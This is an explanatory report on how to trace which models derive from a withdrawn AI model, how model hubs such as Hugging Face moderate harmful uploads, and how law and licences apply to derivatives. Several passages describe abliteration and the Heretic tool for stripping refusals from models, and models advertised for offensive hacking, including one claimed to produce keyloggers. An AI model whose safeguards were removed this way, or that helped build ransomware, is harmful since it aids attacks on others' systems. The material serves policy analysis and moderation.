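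An uncooperative owner can't easily cause a false positive, because the calculation depends only on the original developer having shuffled the data. If Sparrow's website returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from its answers. The main obstacle is that the tester needs to know the order of Heron's training data, which most developers keep private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose part of this order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles.

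**Model Provenance Sets.** In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for a model's ancestors in a pool of candidates. They give Sparrow and every candidate up to 100,000 unfinished sentences and compare the next word each model predicts. The null hypothesis is that all candidates differ equally from Sparrow. The test statistic measures how much closer the nearest candidate is to Sparrow than the average candidate is.

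To calculate the p-value, a program shuffles the differences among the candidates 1,000 times and counts how often the nearest candidate stands out as much as it did in the real data. If the p-value is 5% or less, the program adds that candidate to the set of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats the test. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

With enough sentences, the method should return a set of models that includes every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. In tests with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, it did so 96% of the time and returned an average of 2.1 models. The models were small, with at most 3 billion weights, and the main experiments did not include an owner trying to avoid detection.

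The 95% guarantee is about finding all the ancestors, but someone deciding whether to remove a model should worry more about false accusations. An unrelated model may look unusually similar to Sparrow because its developer used similar training data, and Qiu and colleagues found more of these lookalikes in larger pools. They also suggest treating a high p-value as evidence that a model is not a derivative. That is risky because a high p-value can also mean that the test was too weak or that the true ancestor wasn't in the pool.

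In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether a suspect model has inherited the original's mistakes. They give the original 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep 40 that it consistently and confidently gets wrong, with wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely chooses. They then ask the suspect model the same 40 questions with the options in four different orders, and measure the share of the 160 replies that match the original's mistakes. In one example, a chat version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen3 model agreed on 10.

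Stemma has no exact p-value. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of model pairs they knew were unrelated. At that threshold, it caught 86 of 98 related pairs (87.8%). They assume that the owner hasn't altered the model to evade the test. An owner who knew the questions could train the model to answer them differently, so the researchers suggest using private questions. They also say that Stemma shouldn't be the sole basis for enforcement.

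Detection rates like these depend heavily on how the test is set up. Li and colleagues found that an older output test by Ivica Nikolic and others caught 146 of 160 derivatives (91%), with one false positive in 2,400 unrelated pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the same test caught only 19% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. In many of those pairs, the original received plain text while the derivative received its questions in a chat format. When both received plain text, the older test ranked related pairs above unrelated ones almost perfectly.

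### Which changes defeat which evidence

| Change to Heron | File hash | Weight comparison | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name, no parent tag | Works | Works | Works |
| Quantization | Fails | Usually works | Usually works |
| Fine-tuning | Fails | Usually works | Usually works |
| Merging | Fails | Often finds a link, but not every parent | Often works |
| Renumbered units | Fails | Only some methods work | Works |
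| Added or removed layers | Fails | Only some methods work | Probably works |
| Different model trained on Heron's outputs | Fails | Fails | Unclear |

The last row is partly a matter of definition. Developers often train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. If the new model starts from fresh weights, it inherits some of the old one's behaviour but none of its weights, and Zhu and colleagues would call the two models independent. The Stemma experiments include models labelled as distillations, but these all started from weights in the original's own family, so the experiments don't show whether the test would identify a model trained only on the original's answers.

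### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when a hub uses it to search millions of models. Suppose a hub has 500 models derived from Heron and two million unrelated ones, and a test catches 95% of the derivatives but wrongly flags 0.1% of the unrelated models. It will flag 475 derivatives and about 2,000 unrelated models, so only about 19% of the flags will be right.

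At Stemma's published rates, the hub would flag about 439 derivatives and 20,000 unrelated models, so only 2% of the flags would be correct. Li and colleagues' trial of the older test had one false positive, which suggests a false positive rate of about 0.04%, or more than 800 false flags, though one error is too few to estimate the rate well.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the hub runs the second test only on the 2,475 flagged models, and it catches 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. About 428 derivatives and 20 unrelated models would remain, so 96% of the flags would be right, but the hub would miss 47 more derivatives. Similar training data could also lead both tests to flag the same unrelated models. If the second test wrongly confirmed 30% of the first one's false flags, 600 unrelated models would remain and only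 42% of the flags would be right.

Human reviewers can use evidence that the tests don't. For example, a model uploaded before Heron existed can't be its derivative, and the uploader may have training records. If each review takes half an hour, checking all 2,475 flags would take more than 1,200 hours, while checking only the 448 that remain after an independent second test would take 224.

The hub could also test only models with the same number and size of layers as Heron. If only 20,000 unrelated models match, the first test will wrongly flag about 20 of them, and about 96% of its flags will be right. This would miss derivatives that add layers, as SOLAR-10.7B does.

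The training-order test largely avoids the problem because its p-values can be very small. With a threshold of one in 100 million, the expected number of false flags among two million unrelated models is 0.02, and the test would still catch most of the derivatives in Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments. That makes it the most promising of these tests for searching a whole hub, if developers will share the order of their training data. The search would take a lot of computation, since the hub would have to run every model on at least 100,000 tokens, and on millions for some families.

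### What to keep after a removal, and who should keep it

Most of these tests need something from Heron, so someone has to collect it before the last accessible copy disappears. Comparing weights requires a copy of Heron's weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes. If Heron was withdrawn because it was dangerous, an archive of its weights would contain the dangerous model.

Output tests can work from much smaller records. For Stemma, the archive would need only the 40 questions and Heron's answers, which take about four and a half minutes to prepare. For Model Provenance Sets, the archive could keep Heron's predictions for a fixed list of sentences. The training-order test doesn't need Heron's weights or answers, so the laboratory could delete every copy of the model and still run the test years later from a list of training passages and their positions.

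If an archive keeps only a small record of the original model, researchers can use only the tests that existed when the record was made. With the full weights, they could also use better methods developed later. That is a good reason to keep a copy under tight security, unless possessing it would be illegal or too dangerous.

If nobody kept anything from Heron, investigators could compare its surviving relatives. Sparrow and Heron-Clinic should resemble each other more than either resembles an unrelated model, but this may show only that they share an ancestor. Witness Overlap can help tell siblings from parent–child pairs, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of pair) of 82.4%.

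The developer is the obvious choice to keep the record, since it has the weights and knows the training order. But it may go out of business, and it has an interest in the result if it is accusing someone of copying. A hub can more easily search its own models and could prepare a fingerprint automatically before each deletion. It can't fingerprint a model that was never uploaded to it, though, and other hubs would also need access to the record.

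An independent archive could serve several hubs and check accusations for both sides. Some organisations already have collections that could become one. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the technology company Cisco and the start-up VAIL, used fingerprints of 184 models from Cisco's catalogue and 1,159 from VAIL's. That is far fewer than the millions of models on Hugging Face, but an archive that covered the most popular base models would help to trace a large share of derivatives.

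An archive would have to decide how much to publish. If it published Stemma's questions for Heron, owners could train their models to avoid the telltale answers, but if it kept them secret, an accused owner couldn't check the result independently. In that case, a court or another trusted examiner could repeat the test in private. The training-order test doesn't depend on secrecy, so the archive could publish the evidence for it, subject to any copyright in the passages.

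### Signed records and mixed ancestry

Developers could make much of this tracing unnecessary by publishing signed records of how they made their models. A digital signature shows which key holder issued a record and that nobody has changed it since. If the record includes the hashes of the weight files, anyone can match it to an exact copy of the model, even after the original page is gone. For example, if Microsoft had published a signed list of hashes for Mage-Flow, users could have checked M-vdBerg's mirror against it instead of relying on M-vdBerg's own list.

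A signature doesn't make the record true. Sparrow's uploader could sign a false account of the model's ancestry or leave the record out. A hub could require a record with every upload and penalise people who lie, but it would still need tests to catch them. Signed records are most useful to honest developers who want to show where their models came from.

Chang and colleagues recommend a fuller record, called a model bill of materials. Besides the base model, it can list merges, major datasets, licences, models that generated training data, and organisations that can still update the system. They argue that a publisher's name or country is a poor guide to a model's origins. Their example is the American company NVIDIA, which built some of its Nemotron models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own models.

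For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of its nearest neighbours, the most similar models in the catalogue, were Qwen models. Cisco compared weights, while VAIL compared models' responses to fixed inputs.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
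| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods reproduced the documented order, so traces of the starting weights survived further training and republication under a new name. The middle row is harder to interpret. NVIDIA's own models had about as many Qwen neighbours as expected by chance when compared by weights, but more when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without sharing any weights. The researchers can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues.

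Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as ancestry, but not ordinary training on text that another model wrote. A model can therefore get some of its behaviour from Qwen without counting as a descendant. They recommend treating similarity as a reason to investigate further. To establish descent, they require official documentation, verification of the weights or an authoritative third-party analysis.

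### Does proof of descent justify removal?

Proving that Sparrow came from Heron doesn't by itself give anyone the right to remove it. Heron's licence may have allowed people to publish derivatives, and the laboratory's decision to delete its own page doesn't automatically apply to their pages. A hub can remove Sparrow from its own site if its rules allow that.

How much ancestry matters depends on the reason for removal. In a dispute over copying or a licence, it may be the central question. If the concern is Heron's dangerous flaw, the moderator also needs to know whether Sparrow still has it. Chang and colleagues point out that ancestry can show how a vulnerability might have been passed on, but not that it was. Fine-tuning may have fixed the flaw in Sparrow, and an unrelated model may have the same one. So the moderator should test Sparrow directly, and use its ancestry mainly to decide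 which other models to test first.

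## What do model hubs remove, and does it work?

A hub can remove a model that breaks no law, and it can keep hosting derivatives of a model after the developer withdraws the original. It mostly follows its own rules in both cases. Hugging Face's rules ban content designed for hacking, but in November 2026 the site still hosted several models that their makers advertised for attacking computer systems.

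### How can a hub judge a model?

Suppose someone fine-tunes Heron on reports about software flaws and publishes the result as Heron-Probe. A moderator has to decide whether the model can stay on the hub, given that a company could use it to test its own security and a criminal could use it to break into other people's computers.

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe three possible grounds for the decision. The moderator can judge Heron-Probe by its intended use, usually by reading its name and description. They can wait for evidence of actual misuse, such as a criminal using it in an attack. Or they can judge it by its potential uses, whatever its maker intended. Gorwa and Veale compare these grounds to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility without fault).

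Reading a model's description takes little effort, but the uploader wrote it and can easily change it. Evidence of misuse is more convincing, but it comes after the harm, and a hub can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. If the hub judged models by their potential for misuse, it could remove Heron-Probe before anyone misused it. But it might then have to remove Heron too, because a capable general model can also help with an attack.

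The moderator can also run the model and look at its outputs, as AI Forensics did with image editors. This works well if one bad output is enough to decide the case, such as a fake nude of a real person. It is less useful for hacking, because a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same code.

GitHub bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI to make child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. To decide whether a project breaks this rule, it looks at the project's settings, marketing, documentation and outside links, and at the help its maintainers give users. A project with a bland description can therefore still break the rule if its maintainer teaches people how to undress someone in a photograph.

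GitHub's earlier decisions on deepfake software mostly depended on what the software was meant for. According to Gorwa and Veale, in 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that edited images of women to make them look naked. It left up faceswap, a general tool for swapping faces in videos, although faceswap's developers clearly knew that people would abuse it. Several copies of DeepNude were still on GitHub in late 2023, so even a clear decision may not be thoroughly enforced.

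### What can a hub do besides removing a model?

Hugging Face had no policy for harmful models when it faced its first well-known case. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. A chatbot running the model then posted there more than 30,000 times. Kilcher also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face.

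Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep GPT-4chan online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. The company's staff eventually blocked all access to the model because they could find no licence or access control that would limit it to research. They left its page and the public discussion in place.

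Hugging Face can still use most of the options it considered. *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a list that ranges from asking the uploader for changes to closing the account.

| Measure | Whom it mainly stops |
|---|---|
| Warning label | People who would rather not see the content |
| Lower ranking | People who are browsing and don't know the model's name |
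| No browser demo | People who can't run the model themselves |
| Login or request for access | People who don't want to give their details |
| Removal of the files | People who have no copy and can't find a mirror |
| Account suspension | The uploader, until they open another account |

The label is a "Not For All Audiences" tag that puts a notice in front of the page. Hugging Face staff sometimes request it publicly. For example, no-mad requested it for one repository in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*.

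Gorwa and Veale are sceptical of gating because hubs did not verify the contact details that people gave. Gating may deter someone who is merely curious, but a criminal can enter a false name. Outsiders can't easily tell whether ranking models lower works, because Hugging Face doesn't routinely announce which models it has made less visible.

### Hugging Face's rules and reporting procedure

The current content policy is dated 10 April 2025 and still had that date when the same tracking service last captured it, on 21 October 2026 (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*). It bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. It also requires some uploaders to reduce the risk that others could use their models to make child abuse or pro-terror material. This requirement, which ConductAtlas labels as a duty for Australian users, is the policy's clearest example of judging a model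 by how it could be used.

The rules on hacking depend more on purpose. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". Another line bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". That could apply to a model's outputs, but a model generates nothing until someone prompts it, so it is unclear whether the ability to write malware is enough to break the rule. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* explains that the policy also lets Hugging Face act against risks outside the listed categories.

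To report a model, a user opens a menu on its page, chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes an explanation. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

A public report lets the uploader reply and other people correct a mistaken complaint, but it can also prompt people to download the model before the hub removes it. Someone who finds a model that generates sexual content depicting her may not want to report it on a page that the model's users read. People can send copyright complaints by email instead, and users who disagree with a decision can appeal by email.

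In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) found that only 8.5% of 1.12 million models had any comments or proposed changes. If reporting a model already opened a public discussion at the time, at least 91.5% of those models had no visible report. Most of them were probably harmless, but the figure suggests that a hub can't expect users to check its whole collection.

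Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs should search model descriptions for suspicious keywords, employ people to look for harmful models, and give outsiders a standard complaint form, which they call an evidence pack. The form would list what to submit, such as the prompts used and the resulting outputs. This would help moderators compare complaints, though a victim would still need someone with the skills to run the model.

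### Why did Xi Jinping's models go and Joe Biden's stay?

By November 2023, Hugging Face had removed at least two projects that let users make recordings of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. One was called "XiJinPing Singing", and the other's name referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, a common joke about Xi. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same for the American president, Joe Biden.

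A Hugging Face co-founder gave two reasons for removing one of the Xi models. The licence of the underlying voice software banned political uses, and Hugging Face's own rules banned impersonation without consent. The licence could explain why Hugging Face treated the Biden models differently if they used other software, but the consent rule would still apply to them unless Biden had consented.

The timing made people suspicious, because Hugging Face had confirmed only weeks earlier that China had blocked its site. Hugging Face had also blacked out part of the removal request in its public record. After journalists reported on an early version of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company revealed more of the request and said it came from the rightsholder. Hugging Face published no request for the Winnie-the-Pooh project. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether Chinese officials had pressured anyone.

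Hugging Face may simply have received a complaint about Xi and none about Biden. That would be less worrying than political pressure, but it would still mean the outcome depended on who complained. GitHub had handled similar programs differently. In 2021, a Beijing industry association asked it to remove several that imitated Xi's voice, because they broke Chinese law. Many remained accessible from Europe, so GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

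### The GLM-5.3 derivative

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader, Audnai, had described the derivative as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration disables the small part of a model's internal machinery that triggers refusals. Stokel-Walker found several similar models still online in November (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

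| Model still online | How its maker described it |
|---|---|
| Another GLM-5.3 derivative by Audnai | "Abliterated"; refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests |
| Kimi K3.1 derivative by Audnai | "Unrestricted" |
| GLM-5.3 derivative by dealignai | "Built for offensive cybersecurity"; tested on making ransomware |
| DeepSeek derivative by drowzeys | "Abliterated" and "Cybersecurity-Unleashed" |
| CyberStrike-OffSec by huihui-ai | An offensive security model |

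Marketing could explain why Hugging Face treated Audnai's two GLM-5.3 derivatives differently. The removed model had an offensive purpose in its name, while the other was described only as having few restrictions, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. But dealignai also advertised its model for an offensive purpose, and claimed that it had produced working keyloggers, which secretly record what people type. If Hugging Face removed Audnai's model because of its description, it should have removed dealignai's too.

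The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. It may have received a report about only one of the models, or have been reviewing the others. Like the Xi decision, this one at least shows that a model's presence on the site doesn't mean a moderator has approved it.

### What does a count of 6,500 tagged models mean?

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". These tags are good evidence that someone tried to reduce a model's refusals, but weak evidence that its maker designed it for crime, which is the hacking rule's criterion.

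Heretic is a program that removes refusals from models, so an uploader who adds the tag "heretic" may only be naming the tool they used. Models that don't refuse also have lawful uses. Uploaders choose their own tags, so someone with a criminal purpose can leave them off.

The number can also include the same modification more than once, because a compressed copy of an abliterated model can have the same tag as its source. A moderator could use the tags to decide which models to examine first, but if the hub deleted every model with one of these tags, it would punish uploaders for describing their models honestly.

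### Should a hub host them?

Critics worry about the combination of ability and easy access. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, says that near-frontier ability is now available to anyone, with no guardrails. (CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the subject.)

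Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he objects that Hugging Face saves them the trouble and offers everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, replies that removing refusals only turns a model into an "answering machine" and doesn't make its users criminals. Weidmann sees safety training as censorship. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work led to abliteration, described feeling "a bit torn" in comments to Stokel-Walker.

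Security experts have argued about ordinary hacking tools for much longer. GitHub hosts Metasploit, a collection of working attacks that companies use to test their own systems. Gorwa and Veale describe how, in 2021, GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software while hacking groups were already exploiting the same flaws. Researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then adopted a narrower rule aimed at people who use its servers to deliver malware during an attack. GitHub can disrupt that automatic delivery and still let researchers download the code by hand.

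A hub can't fully copy this solution, because people usually run a downloaded model on their own machines. But it could treat a general model without refusals differently from one whose maker advertises ransomware. Weidmann's defence applies to the general model but is much weaker for dealignai's, because its makers present attacks as its purpose. Removing dealignai's model would not stop an expert, but Hugging Face would no longer offer it to people who couldn't make their own.

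### Has Nvidia changed the policy?

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In October, the US Justice Department was looking into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

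In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. The announcement says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, but it doesn't mention the content policy. ConductAtlas recorded no change to the policy in the seven weeks after the announcement.

### What does the law require of a hub?

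In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for most of what their users upload. Its main exceptions are intellectual property and federal crimes. Several other laws create duties or legal risks for a hub, though legislators wrote most of them with images, text or AI developers in mind.

| Law | What it asks of a hub | Models or only images? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
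| US copyright safe harbour | Remove infringing material after a valid notice, or lose protection from damages | Any file, including a model | In force since 1998 |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request | Images and videos | Signed in May 2025, with a deadline of 19 May 2026 for platforms to comply |
| EU Digital Services Act | Act on illegal material it knows about, and apply its own rules proportionately | Any information users store, so probably models | Fully applicable since February 2024 |
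| EU AI Act | Little directly, since its main duties fall on developers and businesses that use AI | Models | In force, with duties starting in stages |
| UK Protection of Children Act 1978 | Not distribute indecent images of children | Images, and data that can become one | In force |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill | Not supply tools made to create child abuse images | Models | Introduced in February 2025 |

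Copyright law clearly allows a takedown notice about a model file, but it is less clear about when a model infringes. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt makes a model reproduce a protected work, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the work. A model that only imitates an artist's style is a harder case. A hub may not be able to tell which case applies without testing the model.

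The Take It Down Act doesn't require hubs to remove likeness models, even those used to make fake nudes. If a model's page shows fake nudes of a woman as samples, she can demand that the hub remove the pictures and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. But the model's users could still make new pictures, and she would have to report those separately wherever they appeared.

Under the Digital Services Act, a host can become liable if it knows about specific illegal material and doesn't act quickly. It doesn't have to investigate the legality of every upload in detail. That standard works for an obviously illegal picture, but Gorwa and Veale doubt that it works for a complaint that needs scientific testing.

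The Act's extra duties for very large platforms start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face is probably well below that, since Huang says that more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators use it worldwide. It still has the ordinary duties, including enforcing its own terms proportionately. An uploader in the EU whose model it removed could therefore point to similar models that it kept. The policy also offers such users an independent dispute body, according to a clause that ConductAtlas quotes.

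The AI Act has more rules for the developer of GLM-5.3 than for the site that hosts its derivatives. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Gorwa and Veale note that a hub might count as a "distributor" under the Act, but that this would conflict with the EU's protections for hosts. Regulators also have general powers to order online services to cooperate in removing dangerous products, so they could order a hub to help remove a model even if the Act gives the hub few duties.

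UK law comes closest to banning certain models outright. The 1978 Act covers realistic computer-made images of children and data that someone can convert into such images. Gorwa and Veale think some image generators would meet this definition. The Crime and Policing Bill targets the tools more directly, with an offence of making, possessing or supplying something made or adapted to create child abuse images. That wording would fit an adapter trained for the purpose much better than a general image generator that someone misuses. New UK offences often take effect some time after Parliament approves them, so a hub should check the start date before relying on this one.

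### What did removing Audnai's model achieve?

People who had already downloaded the model kept it, as after any takedown, and a hub may even keep serving a deleted model. Gorwa and Veale describe Vault, a storage feature that Civitai announced in April 2024, promising that users would keep access to their favourite models after deletion. If Vault includes models that break Civitai's rules, a takedown hides a model from new users but leaves it available to those who saved it.

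The removal probably didn't make hacking models much harder to find either, because the same site had others. Removing every model with an openly criminal description would make more difference. Their makers might upload them again under less explicit names, as Civitai's users did with banned likeness models, but newcomers would then have to know which names to look for.

Removing models was least effective at preventing new ones. Choksi and colleagues point out that developers usually release a model once and rarely update it. People who remove safeguards keep up by making a new derivative whenever a better base model appears. Audnai had done this with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, and had updated one model only days before Stokel-Walker's article. Hugging Face removed one of Audnai's models but left the account open, so Audnai could keep posting models. Suspending the account would at least have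 taken away Audnai's established page and its followers.

### Would the models move somewhere else?

A banned model can move to another hub, which may have looser rules, as many did from Civitai to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale expect governments and campaigners to pressure the worst hubs through payment companies, app stores and the firms that keep websites running. A hub that lost all of these might survive on a hidden network such as Tor, but casual users would have trouble reaching it.

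Other developers have tried to do without a central host. Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, a hub launched in 2023 on peer-to-peer software so that nobody could moderate it. A newer project, Pirate Face, turns models from Hugging Face into torrents. The project claims in *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* that nobody can ever take its links down.

Pirate Face lists Hugging Face's file hashes, so users can check that nobody has altered the weights. If a court closed the Pirate Face website, anyone who had saved a torrent link could still download the model, as long as the torrent's seeders (the people sharing its files) had at least one complete copy available.

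Pirate Face can't guarantee that last condition. While the original is on Hugging Face, its torrents also download from there, so they may work well with almost no seeders. After a removal, they depend on seeders alone. An illustration on the site shows a model with 1,240 seeders, but the trending models that listed a number had between one and nine, and a 765-gigabyte version of DeepSeek had one.

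Suppose each seeder has a 50% chance of stopping within a year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces them. A model with one seeder then has a 50% chance of disappearing within the year, while a model with seven has less than a 1% chance (0.5⁷). News of a takedown could attract more seeders, so a famous banned model would probably have better odds of surviving, though an obscure one might not attract any.

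Pirate Face also depends on Hugging Face for new material, because people can only submit models that are already there. If Hugging Face removes a model before Pirate Face has processed it, there may be no torrent. Pirate Face plans to let people publish directly, which would remove this weakness, but for now it is mainly a backup. It could preserve a withdrawn research model as well as a harmful one, and its recent activity included a model with "Heretic" in its name.

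### One page, known copies or the whole family?

Suppose a hub decides that Heron-Probe breaks its rules. Heron-Probe has two mirrors, twelve quantizations, six fine-tunes and two merges on the same site, all correctly labelled.

| What the hub removes | Pages removed | Pages left | Risk to innocent derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported page | 1 | 22 | Almost none |
| Every file with the same hash | 3 | 20 | Very low |
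| Heron-Probe and all its descendants | 23 | 0 | High for fine-tunes and merges |

Removing only the reported page is fair to everyone else, but people can still get the same model in many other ways. By matching hashes, the hub can also find the two mirrors and keep checking for new ones automatically. As with the archives of Civitai's models, the hub should check what else a repository contains before deleting it entirely.

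Removing the whole family is more thorough but could also take down harmless descendants. One of the six fine-tunes might be a teaching tool that explains security flaws and refuses to attack anything. A merge might contain only a little of Heron-Probe.

The hub can reduce this risk by removing some derivatives with the original and testing the others. A quantization is meant to behave like its source, so the hub could remove the twelve quantizations and two mirrors immediately, then test the six fine-tunes and two merges. If each test took an hour, this would take one working day. The hub would probably miss a few derivatives, because some real ones have no parent tag.

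A takedown of Heron-Probe should also extend only to models derived from it. Heron-Probe was built from Heron, as was Heron-Clinic, but neither Heron nor Heron-Clinic has anything to do with hacking, so removing them would be a mistake. GitHub made a similar mistake when it disabled thousands of ordinary forks along with the leaked copies of Claude Code.

Owners of the fine-tunes and merges need a chance to respond before they lose their pages. Hugging Face can already ask an uploader for changes, and it could restrict downloads while it waits for a reply. It should immediately block access to a model that makes child abuse images and hear the appeal afterwards. Waiting a few days would do little harm in the case of the teaching tool, and its owner may be able to show that the hacking ability is gone.

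## Do licences bind the people who modify a model?

A licence is a copyright owner's permission to copy, change or share a work, usually on conditions. Most model licences have conditions that also apply to modified versions. Many people who modify models ignore these conditions, and courts might not enforce them all. Deleting a model doesn't normally cancel a licence that its developer has already granted, so many of the remaining copies are legal.

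### What must a derivative keep?

Suppose the laboratory publishes Heron and the hospital wants to publish its fine-tune, Heron-Clinic. The hospital's obligations depend on the kind of licence the laboratory chose.

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use. Under section 4 of Apache 2.0, the hospital must include a copy of the licence, keep the laboratory's copyright notices and mark the files it has changed. It may sell Heron-Clinic and put stricter terms on its own changes. The makers of SOLAR-10.7B, for example, started from the Apache-licensed Mistral 7B and released a chat version that others may not use commercially.

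Copyleft licences require anyone who shares a modified version to give others the same freedoms. Under version 3 of the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, the hospital would have to release all of Heron-Clinic under the GPL and could not add further restrictions. It would also have to provide the source, which the GPL defines as the preferred form for making changes. For a program that is the code, but for a model it could be just the weights, or the training data and training code as well. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024) points out that many developers nevertheless publish models under licences written for software or creative works.

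Under a non-commercial licence such as Creative Commons BY-NC, the hospital could share Heron-Clinic if it credited the laboratory, but nobody could use Heron's part of it commercially. Laufer and colleagues mistakenly call this licence "copyleft". The label is wrong because the licence, unlike BY-NC-SA, doesn't require the hospital to offer its own changes on the same terms.

OpenRAIL, short for Open and Responsible AI Licenses, is the largest family of use-restricted licences, which prohibit particular uses. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is covered by one of them, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which bans harassing people and giving medical advice, among other things. Anyone who shares a derivative must include these bans as enforceable terms in their agreement with its users. The licence also treats a model trained to imitate the original's outputs as a derivative, even if it contains none of the original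 weights.

Some large companies write their own licences. Meta's terms for Llama 4 require anyone who publishes a fine-tune to include the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama". Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, trace the naming rule to Llama 3.1. The earlier Llama 2 licence banned using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. Google's Gemma licence requires people who share a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, which lists banned uses.

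| Licence | What must pass to a derivative | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Licence text, existing notices, a note of what changed | The patent permission ends if the user sues over patents in the work |
| GPL 3.0 | The GPL itself, for the whole derivative, plus the source | A breach, unless the user fixes it in time |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Credit, a link to the licence, the ban on commercial use of the original | A breach, unless the user fixes it within 30 days of discovering it |
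| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Licence text, notices, the list of banned uses | No general termination clause, but the developer may restrict use that breaks the terms |
| Llama 4 | Meta's agreement, "Built with Llama", the naming rule, the list of banned uses | Meta may end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

Merges can make these conditions impossible to meet. The GPL prohibits extra restrictions and OpenRAIL requires them, so a hobbyist who merges a GPL model with an OpenRAIL model can use the result privately but can't publish it without breaking one of the licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) identifies the GPL's ban on extra restrictions as a particular problem for models, because people combine and retrain them in many ways.

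The same paper found that Qwen's developers mostly use Apache 2.0 but also have a usage policy, which their model cards don't mention. Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to follow that policy.

### Does deleting a model revoke its licence?

Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. WizardLM 2 had this licence, so people who had already downloaded the model could keep using, changing and sharing it after Microsoft deleted it. Anyone who gets it from a mirror today can do the same, because Apache 2.0 gives permission to everyone who receives the work. Microsoft could argue that its researchers had no authority to release the model before the safety test, but they published it under the company's name, so users had good reason to rely on the licence.

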